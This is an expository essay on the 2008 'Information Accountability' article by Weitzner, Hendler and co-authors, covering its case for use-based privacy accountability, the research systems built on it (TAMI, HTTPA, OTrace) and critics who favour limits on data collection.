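# Jim Hendler and the 2008 "Information Accountability" Article

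## What the 2008 article argues

*Information Accountability* is a six-page article by Daniel Weitzner, Harold Abelson, Tim Berners-Lee, Joan Feigenbaum, James Hendler and Gerald Jay Sussman. It appeared in June 2008 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. It discusses how a society can protect privacy, copyright and limits on government surveillance once computers make information easy to copy, combine and search. *Information Accountability* argues that society should rely mainly on making uses of information visible and holding people accountable for misuse, and less on keeping the information hidden.

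Hendler is an American artificial intelligence researcher. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's staff profile, *James Hendler*, describes him as an originator of the Semantic Web, an extension of the Web that gives data machine-readable meaning so that programs can combine it and reason over it. He set out the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001 with Ora Lassila and Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web. Hendler says he previously directed Semantic Web and robotics research at the University of Maryland. He moved to Rensselaer in January 2007, about a year and a half before the article came out.

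The byline doesn't show who contributed what, since it lists Weitzner first and the other five alphabetically. A draft agenda for a July 2007 meeting with government research officials (Weitzner 2007, *End-to-End Semantic Accountability Project*) gives some idea of the roles in the wider project. It listed Hendler to speak on lessons from the architecture of the Web and Feigenbaum on what distinguished the work from earlier security research, but it doesn't show which parts of the article either of them wrote. The same six had already issued a technical report at MIT on 13 June 2007 (Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues 2007, *Information Accountability*), in which they complained that an "access restriction perspective" had dominated debates over privacy and copyright.

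### Hiding information and judging its use

People can try to prevent harm from information at several points. Access control uses technical measures, such as passwords, permissions and encryption, to decide in advance who may see the information. Collection limits restrict what anyone may gather or keep, such as a rule against asking job applicants about their health. Use limits restrict what people may do with information, whoever holds it. For example, a rule might bar employers from counting an applicant's health in a hiring decision, however they learned of it.

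In *Information Accountability*, the six authors argue that policy has relied on access control and collection limits for too long. They write that people try to stop information from "escaping" and then lament when it escapes anyway, an approach they call the "hide-it-or-lose-it" perspective. They define their alternative, information accountability, to mean that the use of information should be transparent enough to determine whether a given use is appropriate under a given set of rules, and that the system should make it possible to hold people and institutions accountable for misuse.

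The second part, that someone must be able to act when people break the rules, was added in 2008. Two years earlier, in *Transparent Accountable Data Mining* (Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues, 2006), five of the article's six authors and four colleagues had used "accountability" to mean only that one can check whether people followed the rules. The 2008 wording does not specify who can check. The 2006 paper refers to "authorized parties", who might or might not include the general public, and the 2008 article refers to making bad acts visible to "all concerned". Weitzner later gave a more specific one-sentence version, which MIT News quotes from Politico, in which uses of personal data are visible to the people the data describes.

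The definition rests on a view of how rules work in ordinary life. "Information Accountability" argues that most laws and customs do not enforce themselves, yet most people follow most of them most of the time, partly because complying is often easier than violating them and partly because people know that someone may later check the record. The MIT Decentralized Information Group, which Weitzner co-founded, later illustrated this with parking: drivers obey the signs even when no warden is in sight, and some of those who don't are fined. Computer security instead tries to make violations impossible. The article accepts that its own approach will allow some violations, and argues that neither a law nor a system that helps enforce it should be judged by whether it achieves perfect compliance.

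### Why hiding fails

"Information Accountability" begins its case against the older approach with the problem of copying. Restricting access to one copy of a fact does little if the same fact is openly available elsewhere on the Web, so controlling "a single instance of personal data" cannot guarantee privacy. Weitzner and colleagues had noted in the 2006 paper that storage was now so cheap that keeping everything often cost less than deciding what to discard, and that the cost of searching it all was falling quickly.

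Inference makes the problem worse. An analyst with enough public details about a person can often work out, with high accuracy, a private fact that the person never disclosed, even if it isn't on the Web. The article draws on research that includes Latanya Sweeney's work on k-anonymity, a standard for releasing records in which each person's entry looks the same as those of at least k − 1 others.

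"Information Accountability" also argues against relying on advance consent to protect privacy. During the e-commerce boom of the late 1990s, the World Wide Web Consortium, the Web's standards body, developed the Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, a standard for machine-readable privacy policies that a user's software could compare with the user's own preferences. Weitzner, a co-author of the article, was the consortium's policy director and had testified about P3P to a US Senate committee. The article argues that even if P3P worked fully, letting people make a choice about every request for their data would overwhelm them with many specific decisions, especially if those decisions had to cover every future use by the collector and by third parties. People should not, it argues, have to agree in advance to "complex policies with unpredictable outcomes". It adds that people who see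 no prospect of redress have little reason to attend to privacy choices at all. Weitzner stated the lesson more bluntly in a talk two months after the article appeared, *Architecture of Accountable Systems* (Weitzner 2008), saying that technical tools can help carry out public policy but cannot substitute for it.

These arguments support somewhat different conclusions. Copying and inference weaken the case for restricting access to information that is already circulating or that others can reconstruct. They don't weaken the case for restricting access to a fact that nobody has released and nobody can guess. The consent argument shows that individuals cannot control the collection of their own data one request at a time. A legislature could respond with the use limits that "Information Accountability" favors, but it could also forbid some kinds of collection outright, which would spare people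 the choices just as well.

### Alice and the employer

The article's main example is a woman named Alice, the mother of a three-year-old with a severe chronic illness. She buys books about the illness online, searches the Web, and joins support networks and chat rooms for parents. Then she applies for a job and the employer turns her down. She suspects that a background check found her online activity and marked her as likely to bring high family health costs.

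Someone who thinks of privacy as hiding information will ask how Alice's information got out. They will ask whether the bookshop had promised to keep her purchases confidential, whether AOL, the internet company whose search service she used, had promised never to release her searches, and whether the chat service guarded against lurkers noting down who was present. They might even conclude that Alice should have read the privacy policies before she used the sites. "Information Accountability" calls this focus "misplaced". It argues that the employer, rather than the bookshop, AOL or the chat service, caused the actual harm by refusing her the job on grounds that were inappropriate, discriminatory and possibly illegal.

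"Information Accountability" gives a further reason for placing the wrong in the employer's use of the information. Alice may well want people to know that she takes an interest in her child's illness, since that is how she finds other parents in the same position. If concealment is her only protection from employers, she must give up contact with those parents to be safe, which the article counts as a loss of her freedom of association. A rule against the employer's use of the information would protect her without that loss. Weitzner (2007), in *Beyond Secrecy*, made the same argument about a harder case, in which an employer finds a video of an applicant entering an AIDS clinic or a mosque. Even if the applicant has already made the fact public, Weitzner argued, the law should bar the employer from acting on it and should attach real penalties.

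This is a persuasive argument about where blame belongs, but the remedy depends on knowledge that Alice lacks. She only suspects why she was rejected, and a rule against misuse does little for someone who cannot find out that misuse took place. The remedy therefore relies heavily on the visibility half of the definition. The example also suits the thesis rather well because the harm comes from a single decision by an identifiable employer. "Information Accountability" describes a different kind of harm elsewhere. People who fear that someone is watching them may avoid controversial reading or certain groups, even if no employer or lender ever acts against them. Use limits might calm that fear if people trusted them, but the article does not show that people would.

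### The same pattern in copyright and security

Digital rights management (DRM), software that stops a buyer from copying a file, is copyright's counterpart to hiding information. The article argues that DRM frustrates honest customers and protects the work badly, and it cites Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, who wrote in early 2007 that DRM had not worked and probably never would. Apple soon began to sell some songs without DRM at a higher price, with the purchaser's name and other identifying details inside each file. Buyers could copy these songs freely, but anyone who shared one with "a hundred million closest friends" would leave a trail back to the sale. The article describes this as a basic form of information accountability. A drawback is that Apple could make its customers answerable only by attaching personal information to their music. Creative Commons, a family of public copyright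 licences, is a gentler example. The licences state what others may do with a work but don't block them from doing more. In *Information Accountability*, a short talk given in June 2007, Weitzner (2007) summed this up as open terms with after-the-fact enforcement where needed.

"Information Accountability" uses airline passenger screening as its government example. It suggests that citizens may accept security agencies running aggressive searches across many databases to find terrorists, but do not accept the same searches of the same data for ordinary domestic crime. Access control does little to help with this distinction, because the agency already has the data and much of it is public. The two searches differ in their purpose, so the rule has to restrict the purposes for which the agency may use the data.

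### The credit-reporting law as a model

"Information Accountability" cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 as proof that such a scheme can run at scale. Credit bureaus had collected large amounts of personal information during the 1960s, and lawmakers wanted to protect privacy and accuracy while still letting lenders analyse as much useful data as possible. According to the article, Congress did this without limiting what the bureaus could collect. Bureaus may analyse the data more or less as they like to produce a credit score, but others may use the result only for credit or employment purposes, never for marketing or other profiling, and violations carry strict penalties.

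Consumers have the right to see what a bureau holds about them, which "Information Accountability" calls transparency. Accountability applies when someone uses information about a person to make a decision against them, such as refusing a loan or a job. This is called an adverse action, and whoever takes it must justify it by citing the specific data in the report. A consumer who finds an error can demand a correction, and a bureau that fails to correct it faces stiff financial penalties.

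"Information Accountability" concludes, contrary to most thinking about privacy, that this kind of accountability requires keeping data, because nobody can judge a past decision without a record of what went into it. It says the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers nearly every adult in the United States, and calls it a success over "the past 40 years" and a worthy model for other large systems, but gives no figures for errors, complaints or penalties.

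The model partly fits Alice's case. Employment is one of the permitted purposes, so a law based on the model would not by itself stop an employer from consulting a file on her, but it would require the employer to name the information behind the refusal. To win, she would still need a separate rule, from discrimination law for example, barring employers from holding a child's illness against a parent.

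### A new definition of privacy

The article closes by revising the field's best-known definition of privacy. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the American scholar Alan Westin defined privacy as the claim of people, groups and institutions to decide when, how and how far information about them "is communicated to others". Computer scientists took up the same idea. In a 1974 paper on computer security that Weitzner liked to quote in his talks, Saltzer and Schroeder defined privacy as the ability to determine whether, when and to whom information "is to be released". According to Weitzner, the long habit of treating privacy as confidentiality is the main reason four decades of work on access control left people more exposed than before.

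"Information Accountability" keeps Westin's definition of privacy but changes its ending. Privacy becomes the claim to determine when, how and to what extent information about oneself "is used lawfully and appropriately by others". In a talk the previous December (*Invited Essay*, 2007), Weitzner had only replaced "communicated to" with "used by". Under Westin's definition, the individual decides what others learn. The two added adverbs make the individual's claim depend on what counts as lawful and appropriate, which someone else will usually settle. The article does not discuss this change. It says only that Westin's work remains essential for understanding the role of privacy in a free society, and that his definition has become "incomplete".

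### Replacing access control or adding to it

Several sentences in these texts read like a call to give up on access control. The 2006 paper calls the perspective of preventing access "inadequate and obsolete" and offers a replacement. The abstract of the 2007 report proposes systems oriented toward accountability "rather than information security and access restriction". The line under the 2008 article's title describes access control and encryption as "no longer capable of protecting privacy".

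The proposals are milder. "Information Accountability" argues that accountability should become "a primary means" of dealing with appropriate use, not the only one, and concludes that information policy cannot reach its goals by restricting the flow of information "alone". For passenger data, it proposes use rules "in addition to" limits on access and collection. The 2006 paper's abstract calls it obsolete to treat every privacy problem as a problem of access, but the next sentence proposes "supplementing" access control with new mechanisms, not abandoning it. The paper later states that access restriction "alone cannot suffice" and that techniques for analysing data without exposing it are certainly necessary in some contexts.

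The architecture that Weitzner presented in August 2008 also keeps access control, and adds a usage log that records who used which information and for what purpose. In *Beyond Secrecy*, from around the same time, Weitzner wrote that access control "will remain vital", above all for preserving anonymity, and gave an example from Berkeley. A computer vision experiment on the campus had captured images of Iranian women students protesting against human rights violations in Iran, and the researchers had put the images on their website. The students were safe in California, but many of their relatives were in Iran, and the department took the pictures down as soon as it saw the danger. No American limit on how the pictures could be used would have held the Iranian government accountable, so the only protection was to keep that government from seeing them.

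Later statements are even plainer. In 2011 Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, in *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, described accountability as a way "to complement preventive measures" and added that it would not solve the problem of online privacy by itself. In 2013 the MIT group wrote that it was proposing "a complement, instead of an alternative, to access control". These statements agree with what the 2008 article proposes, though they cannot settle what its authors meant at the time.

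"Information Accountability" is more willing to compromise on collection limits. It praises a credit-reporting law that it says protects privacy without restricting collection. In the December 2007 talk, Weitzner said it would be better to be "loose about what is collected and strict about usage". The 2006 paper acknowledges that favouring use limits over collection limits is "unconventional and perhaps controversial".

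## The systems built to make information use accountable

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is one law governing one kind of file. On the Web, data passes between organisations that follow different rules and keep separate records, if they keep any. *Information Accountability* calls for three technical components to make uses of this data visible: logs, a common language for rules, and reasoning tools.

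The logs would record any use of information that might matter to a rule. At first they would resemble ordinary network and database logs, but they would also contain the data's provenance (where it came from and what people had done to it), notes on how someone used it, and the rules known to apply. The common language would let a program at one organisation read rules written by another. In the December 2007 talk *Information Accountability*, Weitzner listed a candidate called AIR, short for Accountability in RDF. RDF is the Semantic Web's standard format for data. The reasoning tools would compare the logged use with the rules to determine whether someone may use a piece of data for a given purpose, or whether a chain of inferences is allowed given where the underlying data came from.

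Work on two of the systems began before the article. The National Science Foundation funded the Policy Aware Web from October 2004 and Transparent Accountable Data Mining from September 2005, according to a project list that Weitzner (2008) compiled in November 2008. Hendler co-wrote a paper from each project.

### Proving a right to see a photograph

In the mid-2000s, someone who wanted to share pictures online with a loosely defined group could show them to everyone, show them to no one, or do the tedious work of handing out passwords. In *Towards a Policy-Aware Web*, Kolovski, Katz, Hendler, Weitzner and Berners-Lee proposed that the owner instead publish a rule and let in anyone who could prove they met it.

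Their example is a Girl Scout troop that lets only Girl Scouts and their parents see photographs of its events. Jane, whose daughter Mary is in the troop, wants to look. Her software has to supply a proof that Jane is Mary's parent and that Mary is a Girl Scout. The server doesn't need a list of parents, because it only has to check that the conclusion follows. In the paper's notation, the requester submits statements π₁ to πₙ, the last of which is that she may see the information. The simplest checker tests whether

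{π₁, …, πₙ₋₁} ∪ P ⊢ πₙ

which means that the earlier statements, together with the published policy P, logically entail the last one. This puts the work of finding a justification on the person asking. It also lets an outsider audit the decision, since anyone with the rule and the proof can repeat the check.

A proof can be valid and still rest on a false statement. Kolovski and colleagues describe a laboratory that admits anyone who has one of its email addresses and asks on a workday. An impostor who enters a real member's address satisfies the logic. They proposed a callback to confirm the address, which the impostor would fail, but acknowledged that this approach "does not seem to generalize well".

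The prototype was more modest than the Girl Scout example. It was a shared calendar with photographs, and each event or picture could have its own rule. Users logged in with ordinary accounts, and the application did the reasoning itself, filtering out whatever the rules didn't allow them to see. Getting the requester's software to generate proofs, establishing identity reliably across the Web, and coping with contradictory statements were all left for future work. Such contradictions are inevitable on an open network, and most logic-based systems could not tolerate them.

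All of this was access control. The rules were public and more flexible than a password list, but they determined in advance who could see a photograph, and the design did not record what Jane did with it afterwards. The project contributed to accountability by giving a program a way to check a decision against a published rule, and other people a way to check the program's reasoning.

### John Doe and the child-support debt

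Transparent Accountable Data Mining applied that idea to organisations that already have the data. Weitzner and colleagues illustrated it with an invented passenger, John Doe, who flies from New York to Chicago in June 2004. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses his booking to test a screening programme, and his name and birth date match an entry on the no-fly list. A clerical error has removed the street address from the booking, and a commercial data vendor has several addresses for people with that name. Doe has long since taken the flight, so nobody can ask him for his address. A TSA employee alerts the Joint Terrorism Task Force in New York, whose agents investigate a John Doe on Main Street. They find no link to terrorism, but they learn from a state website that he owes a large amount of child support, and he is eventually arrested.

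The man on Main Street was not the passenger, and the TSA and the task force each broke a rule. The TSA could share information about a person only if it reasonably believed that he was connected to terrorism. The task force could use the information it received only in ways consistent with the reason for collecting it, which was to find terrorists.

The proposed system would catch these failures with three programs. An inference engine searches the data for suspicious matches and compares actions with the rules. A truth maintenance system stores the facts, their sources, and the inference steps behind each conclusion. At critical moments, such as before an agency shares a file or makes an arrest, a proof generator uses those records to try to prove that the facts support the action and the rules permit it.

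In Doe's case, the stored reasons would show airport officials that the match depended on an address. An official could ask him for proof of address without revealing the one on file, see that the two differed, and let him board. If a TSA employee tried to send his file to the task force, the proof generator would look for evidence of a terrorist link, find none, and issue a warning. If the agents then proposed to arrest him over child support, the proof would fail again, even if he owed the money, because the rules bar using passenger-screening data for that purpose.

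Weitzner and colleagues thought that existing audit and verification tools could handle the wrong address and the improper sharing. Someone can check an address before relying on it, and a sharing rule applies at an identifiable moment, when the file leaves the agency. A rule about purpose is harder to apply in advance because, even if the data is accurate and the agency holds it lawfully, no violation exists until someone uses it for the wrong purpose, perhaps long after collection. The judgment therefore has to come after the agency has the data, though not necessarily after the harm. The proof generator runs when someone proposes an arrest, so it could prevent the arrest if the agents consult it.

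The sharing rule is also harder to apply mechanically than this suggests. Doe did match the no-fly list, and a program can't easily decide whether an ambiguous match amounts to a reasonable belief. Weitzner and colleagues raise a similar objection to a rival approach, which uses cryptography to limit what an investigator's queries can reveal. They argue that privacy laws often depend on judgments such as "probable cause", which can't always be reduced to a computable definition. The same objection applies to a program that has to prove compliance with those laws.

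### Turning a statute into code

Much of the design was still a plan in 2006. The team had invented a transaction log for Doe's case, worked out how to convert it to RDF, and written one law as a rule that a program could run. They described this law, the federal child-support statute behind Doe's arrest, as short and close to mathematical logic. They tried the rule on an invented debtor, Joe, who owes support for a child named Sue.

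| | Statute as quoted in the paper | Rule as coded | Facts about Joe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | Over $5,000, or unpaid for more than a year | Over $1,000 | $1,500, with no dates |
| State of mind | Wilful failure to pay | No test | Nothing recorded |
| Residence | Child lives in another state | Parent and child live in different states | Joe in New York, Sue in Massachusetts |

The rule classifies Joe as a "DeadbeatDad", and Weitzner and colleagues report that it ran successfully. But under the statute as quoted, a debt of $1,500 counts only if it has gone unpaid for more than a year and the parent has wilfully failed to pay. The facts about Joe establish neither condition, so the program applied its rule correctly but reached a conclusion that the law does not support.

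The team may have simplified the rule for the demonstration, though they present it as expressing the passage they quote. The dollar threshold is easy to correct, and the one-year alternative needs only a date in the record. Wilfulness is harder, because a program can test for it only after somebody, such as a judge, has decided what the parent intended and entered the answer. A proof from such a system shows that an action complied with the rule as coded. It doesn't show that the code matches the law, and a coding mistake would affect every case the program handled. There is a similar mistake in the earlier calendar project, where Kolovski and colleagues describe a student who wants only his adviser to see his work calendar, but their sample rule lets any professor in his research group see it.

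Longer laws would require more of these choices. The team had started on the Privacy Act, which has more than 20 rules about what federal agencies may collect and disclose, and found that a program would have to consult other sources to apply some of them. In practice, someone would also have to trace a transaction through several agencies and join their records into one file, which the team assumed had already been done when they invented their log. Weitzner and colleagues note that a national network against terrorism would have to connect 17,784 state and local law enforcement agencies, 30,020 fire departments and 5,801 hospitals, among others.

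A follow-on project began in October 2008. According to its description on Grantome, a database of research grants, the researchers built working systems that could automatically judge whether a use of information complied with coded rules and explain the result in terms people could read.

### HTTPA: records that follow the data

Reasoning tools are of little use if the record ends when data moves to another organisation. Seneviratne set out to fix this in *Accountable Systems* (2014), an MIT doctoral thesis supervised by Berners-Lee and Lalana Kagal. The thesis extends HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to exchange pages, to create HTTPA (Hypertext Transfer Protocol with Accountability).

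Under HTTPA, the owner of a photograph or a medical record attaches machine-readable usage restrictions to it, such as "no commercial use", "delete after 30 days" or "do not share outside the organisation". When a browser asks for the item, the server sends the restrictions, and the browser must agree to them before the server records the exchange and releases the item. HTTPA doesn't prevent the user from then breaking the terms, but the user's software records later actions, such as editing the photograph or posting it elsewhere.

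Both ends send their records to the Provenance Tracking Network, a set of servers run by different organisations or volunteers. The network stores who did what to which item, when, and under which restrictions, but not the item itself. Several servers keep copies of each record and compare them periodically, so no single operator can change the history unnoticed. The owner can log in and press an "Audit" button to see the item's history.

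Seneviratne gives the example of a woman who marks a photograph as non-commercial. An employee of an advertising company edits the photograph and reposts it with the restriction still attached. A colleague finds the edited version and mistakenly uses it in an advertisement. The woman could use the audit trail to trace the misuse to the colleague, who had agreed to her terms. But if the colleague had downloaded the picture with HTTPA software and then edited or posted it with ordinary software, the trail would have broken. HTTPA is therefore better at catching careless users than determined ones, who can avoid it by switching programs.

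To test the network's performance, Seneviratne ran it for 24 hours on 100 computers belonging to PlanetLab, a shared research network. Every second, a script made one request to read a record and one to write a record, 86,400 of each in all. Writing took longer because the software first had to look for the newest version of the record and could wait up to five seconds for it. Reboots and resource limits left only 78 of the machines working by the end, but response times did not change significantly. Seneviratne concluded that there were "no technical barriers for it to scale". This goes beyond what the test showed, because two requests a second is a tiny load for a system meant to serve the whole Web. Seneviratne acknowledges later in the thesis that a stress test with very large numbers of requests and very large logs had yet to be done.

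Two user studies tested whether people wanted such a system. In the first, 25 participants set up medical profiles in a prototype called Transparent Health, marked some items as sensitive, and chose who could use them and for what. Seneviratne then simulated a series of events, including one in which a pharmacist passed medication details to a marketing firm. When participants audited their records, 21 said they liked being able to see how authorised staff had used their information, and 18 agreed that the events the system flagged were privacy violations. Asked to imagine themselves as health workers under audit, 16 said they would agree to use the system, and the others said they would do so only if a law required it.

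For the other study, Seneviratne recruited 56 people online to contribute photographs and another 105 to caption them. Of the contributors, 89% wanted to know how others reused pictures they had shared. The most common licence, chosen by 24%, forbade both changes and commercial use. In the caption group, 60% had altered a picture from the Web before, but only 19% of those had checked its licence. The group captioned a picture without the accountability tool, then tried to do so with the tool, which displayed the licence. Seneviratne reports that people edited and shared restricted pictures without the tool but held back from doing so when they used it.

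This is the thesis's best evidence that accountability tools can change behaviour, but it doesn't show why they do. The tool displayed the licence on screen, so people may have responded to that notice rather than to the prospect of a later audit. Participants also worked first without the tool and then with it, and the first round's results were self-reported while the second's came from the tool's logs. The health study doesn't answer this question either, because its misuse was scripted and no real pharmacist had to decide whether to risk getting caught. Seneviratne recognised that hospitals had little to gain from a system that might expose them to lawsuits, and suggested that governments might need to intervene.

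### OTrace and the missing second witness

OTrace, a more recent protocol from Weitzner's group at MIT, is designed to depend on law. Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner intended it for services to which people deliberately give their data (*Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment*, 2025). Their main example is open banking, in which a customer lets a budgeting app read her bank account. The customer also has a traceability agent, a service that tracks what the bank and the app do with her information.

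Both companies must send attestations to the agent, which are formal statements of what they have done. These cover the customer's consent, agreements to share data, each transfer, each use inside a company, and responses to requests such as deletion. If a company attests to one thing and does another, a regulator can use the false statement against it.

When data moves between two companies, both report it to the agent. For example, if the app reads a customer's transactions, the app and the bank each report which data moved, when, and for what purpose. Liao and colleagues compare this to double-entry bookkeeping. They assume that the bank, which is already closely regulated, reports honestly, so a missing or inconsistent report from the app will stand out. The agent passes on deletion requests itself, so it knows that a response is due. These checks protect completeness, meaning that no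 attestation is missing. A complete set can still contain a false attestation, because the agent can see that the app has reported a deletion but can't search the app's computers for remaining copies.

No other party witnesses what a company does with data internally. Suppose the app uses the customer's transactions to guess that she is ill. The bank has a record only of the original transfer, and the agent has only what the app reports. Special hardware or cryptography could enforce limits on what the app does with the data, but Liao and colleagues consider these methods too costly and complex for this purpose. They rely instead on what they call covert-accountability, in which a company that departs from the protocol is more likely to be identified and face legal consequences. How well this deters a company depends on how likely and how severe those consequences are.

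A company that adopts OTrace would promise its customers to report its uses of their data. If it left one out, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat the omission as a deceptive practice, much as it treats a broken privacy policy. Liao and colleagues argue that OTrace would also make enforcement cheaper, since regulators would start with an existing record and many customers could watch for problems.

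That is plausible for transfers between companies. It helps much less with an internal use that a company never reported, because that use won't appear in the record. Liao and colleagues recount that Facebook had been under an FTC order with regular outside audits since 2011, yet those audits missed the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of data from more than 87 million profiles. And if the bank is no more trustworthy than the app, the cross-checks have no reliable source to check against. Consent records then depend on the customer noticing mistakes, and all the other attestations depend on legal penalties.

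This gap matters for the 2008 article's main example. The employer who turned Alice down made that decision internally, as most employers and lenders do. A system like OTrace might show her that the employer had obtained information about her child's illness, but she would still have to rely on the employer to learn why it turned her down.

OTrace has attracted some interest from industry. In April 2023, MIT CSAIL's *MIT Future of Data publishes a new white paper* announced a white paper on traceability and included supportive statements from executives at Visa, Fidelity and MassMutual. MIT Future of Data, the initiative behind the project, released early code in April 2024. Two master's theses developed the software further. Wen (2024), in *Enhancing User Data Privacy and Trust*, built a web service for the protocol. Farooq (2025), in *Data Traceability via OTrace Concepts and Implementation*,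 built a new version on top of OAuth, a standard that lets people give one online service limited access to their account at another. Farooq calls the result a "model deployment", and no bank or app appears to have reported using OTrace with real customers by late 2026.

A different scheme for sharing personal data between companies has progressed further. In April 2026 the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), which promotes the movement of personal data between services, announced that its registry of trusted recipients had completed a pilot. DTI (2026) reported that the registry had far exceeded its goal of ten companies and that one platform was using it to help decide which companies could receive users' data. Because the platform decides before any data moves, the registry is a tool for access control.

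## The case for keeping limits on collection and access

OTrace relies on each company to report how it uses data internally. Critics of use limits see that reliance as a reason to restrict what companies collect, since a company can't misuse data it never had.

In *Deregulating Collection*, Helen Nissenbaum (2017), a philosopher by training who works on information technology, criticizes what she calls "big data exceptionalism". This is the position that the law should regulate only the use of data, because rules on collection would deprive society of the benefits of data science. She argues that the position rests on ambiguous terms and exaggerated claims about the public interest, and that it fits the dominant companies' business model suspiciously well. Chris Hoofnagle (2014), then a law lecturer at Berkeley, drew on years of involvement in consumer privacy lawsuits when he told a US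 government agency, in *Comments on PCAST Report*, that use rules are "very difficult to enforce".

Both were arguing against a wider policy idea rather than the 2008 article. Hoofnagle's comment and the attached essay discuss proposals from presidential advisers and the World Economic Forum, and don't mention the article. The objections apply to it only in part, because "Information Accountability" called for use rules in addition to collection limits for airline passenger data. But it also presented the Fair Credit Reporting Act as a model, and Hoofnagle's essay is about that law's record.

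In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) doesn't object to gathering or sharing information as such either. In her view, privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that fit the norms of its setting, such as medicine or friendship. Those norms cover whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared. On this theory, Alice could discuss her child's illness with other parents, but passing that information to an employer could still violate her privacy, even if the employer then hired her. The 2008 article instead locates the harm in the employer's refusal to hire her.

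### What the President's advisers recommended

By the mid-2010s, regulating use had become a popular alternative to asking people for consent. Landau (2015) shared the doubts about consent raised in the 2008 article, and explained in *Science* that notice makes little sense when companies collect data in many tiny amounts.

The most prominent official statement of the idea had come in May 2014, when the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) recommended in *Big Data and Privacy* that policy focus more on actual uses of data and less on its collection and analysis. Its main reason was that nobody can reliably tell when data are collected which will prove sensitive. A home alarm that responds to gestures may contain an ordinary phone camera, which records far more than the alarm needs. Two harmless data sets may reveal something private when an analyst combines them,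 perhaps with an algorithm invented after the data were collected. PCAST concluded that governments could enforce limits on collection and retention only through "severe and economically damaging measures". It argued that a use is easier to regulate because it happens at a definite moment, has a purpose, and is where the harm occurs.

PCAST cited the 2008 article in a footnote on research into machine-readable privacy policies. To argue against relying on access control, the council cited a later paper by Lalana Kagal and Abelson, one of the article's six authors. It also cited Nissenbaum's earlier work on context to support its approach, three years before *Deregulating Collection* appeared.

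In *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions* (2014), security expert Bruce Schneier called the push for use-only rules a lobbying effort by American business. He guessed that companies expected to loosen the use rules gradually once they had the data. The council's privacy working group included Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, and Microsoft's Craig Mundie, who had published an essay in favour of regulating use. Their interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, though they don't refute it. The same suspicion fits the 2008 article less well, since it lists the National Science Foundation and IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, as funders and names no company among them.

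### Harm before anyone uses the data

"Information Accountability" describes privacy rights as protection from the power that others gain over people "through the use of personal information". Nissenbaum thinks this power arises before the information is used. In a lecture reported in the Brown Daily Herald's *NYU professor questions big data collection* (2016), she argued that governments and companies gain power over people simply by having their data, "even if they don't exercise it". Schneier (2016), in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, connects her argument to the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who treats domination as the ability to interfere in someone else's affairs. On that view, a servant with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time.

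A reader replied under Schneier's post that governments already have the physical power to do much worse than read people's email. The reader argued that if domination means the legal authority to interfere arbitrarily, limits on use can prevent it. Nissenbaum's wording is compatible with this reply, since she objects to others having power to act "in an arbitrary way". A use limit makes the holder's power less arbitrary if courts reliably enforce it, but does very little if a company can rewrite it next year.

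The 2008 article's concession about the fear of being watched also counts against the view that all the harm comes from how information is used. In *Why Collection Matters*, Brookman and Hans (2013) argue that a company's internal safeguards can't do much about this fear because ordinary customers can't see them. A usage log that customers could inspect might reassure some of them. Neither text measures how much people hold back because of it, so the size of the effect remains open.

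Brookman and Hans, who both worked at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, list five dangers of collection: breaches, snooping by employees, unwelcome new uses, government access, and the chilling of speech and behaviour. One of their examples of snooping is a Google engineer who read teenagers' chats and call logs and used what he learned to manipulate them. They argue that internal controls can fully deal only with new uses, because only those are entirely up to the company. Even then, the company may change its policy, or go bankrupt and have to sell its assets.

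PCAST describes the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, in which thieves took about 100 million debit card numbers and PINs. The PINs had been unencrypted only briefly. Fraud was already illegal, so another rule against misuse would have done little to stop the thieves, who had no reason to keep a log. Holding Target responsible for poor security could encourage it to take more care, but this would penalize the company for failing to control access.

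Brookman and Hans consider deletion the most effective safeguard for data that a company already has. PCAST, however, doubted that anyone can be sure of destroying data, and advised policymakers to assume that data is permanent once created. PCAST took this as a reason to regulate use. But the same doubt is at least as good a reason to limit collection, because if deletion is unreliable, the surest protection against theft is not to gather the data.

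PCAST's argument about unforeseeable sensitivity is persuasive for cameras and other sensors, but it doesn't cover every case. The council acknowledged that a program may collect digital information unrelated to its stated purpose, and that people can in principle recognise this "over-collection". In the Brown lecture, Nissenbaum gave the example of Google's Street View vehicles, which picked up unencrypted Wi-Fi signals while photographing streets. People could see that the photography didn't require this data without predicting what future algorithms might do with it. PCAST also left room for collection rules in plainly private settings, such as when someone's health is being measured.

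### Finding and punishing misuse

Alice only suspects why the employer refused her, and Hoofnagle's comment suggests that the employer might not be able to reconstruct the reason either. He wrote that companies often lack access controls and can't identify which employees had access to customer data, so they can't tell how anyone used it. This makes access control a precondition for accountability, since a usage log is of little use if the company doesn't know who opened the file.

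Hoofnagle also objected that PCAST did not count analysis as a use. He cited Edward Snowden's allegation that National Security Agency employees passed around sexually explicit pictures the agency had intercepted. The employees made no official decision with the pictures, so they might argue that they never "used" them. This objection is weaker against the 2008 article because the reasoning tools it proposed would check inferences as well as final decisions.

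Detection can fail badly, as it did in the Cambridge Analytica case, when FTC-ordered audits of Facebook missed the harvesting of tens of millions of profiles. Only about 270,000 people had installed the quiz app that gathered the data, but Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect information about users' friends, so most of the people affected had never used the app. Facebook learned in 2015 that the app's developer had passed the data on, demanded its deletion, and accepted assurances that it had been deleted. The public learned the scale of the harvesting in 2018. The privacy blogger Dissent (2018), in *Facebook in the Spotlight*, quotes Hoofnagle as writing that the FTC's much-admired approach was suffering "a crisis of legitimacy".

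If the app's developer had kept an honest log of what happened to the data, that log might have exposed the transfer sooner. A limit on what apps could collect would have protected the friends without anyone having to detect misuse. Facebook had announced such a limit in 2014, too late to recover the data.

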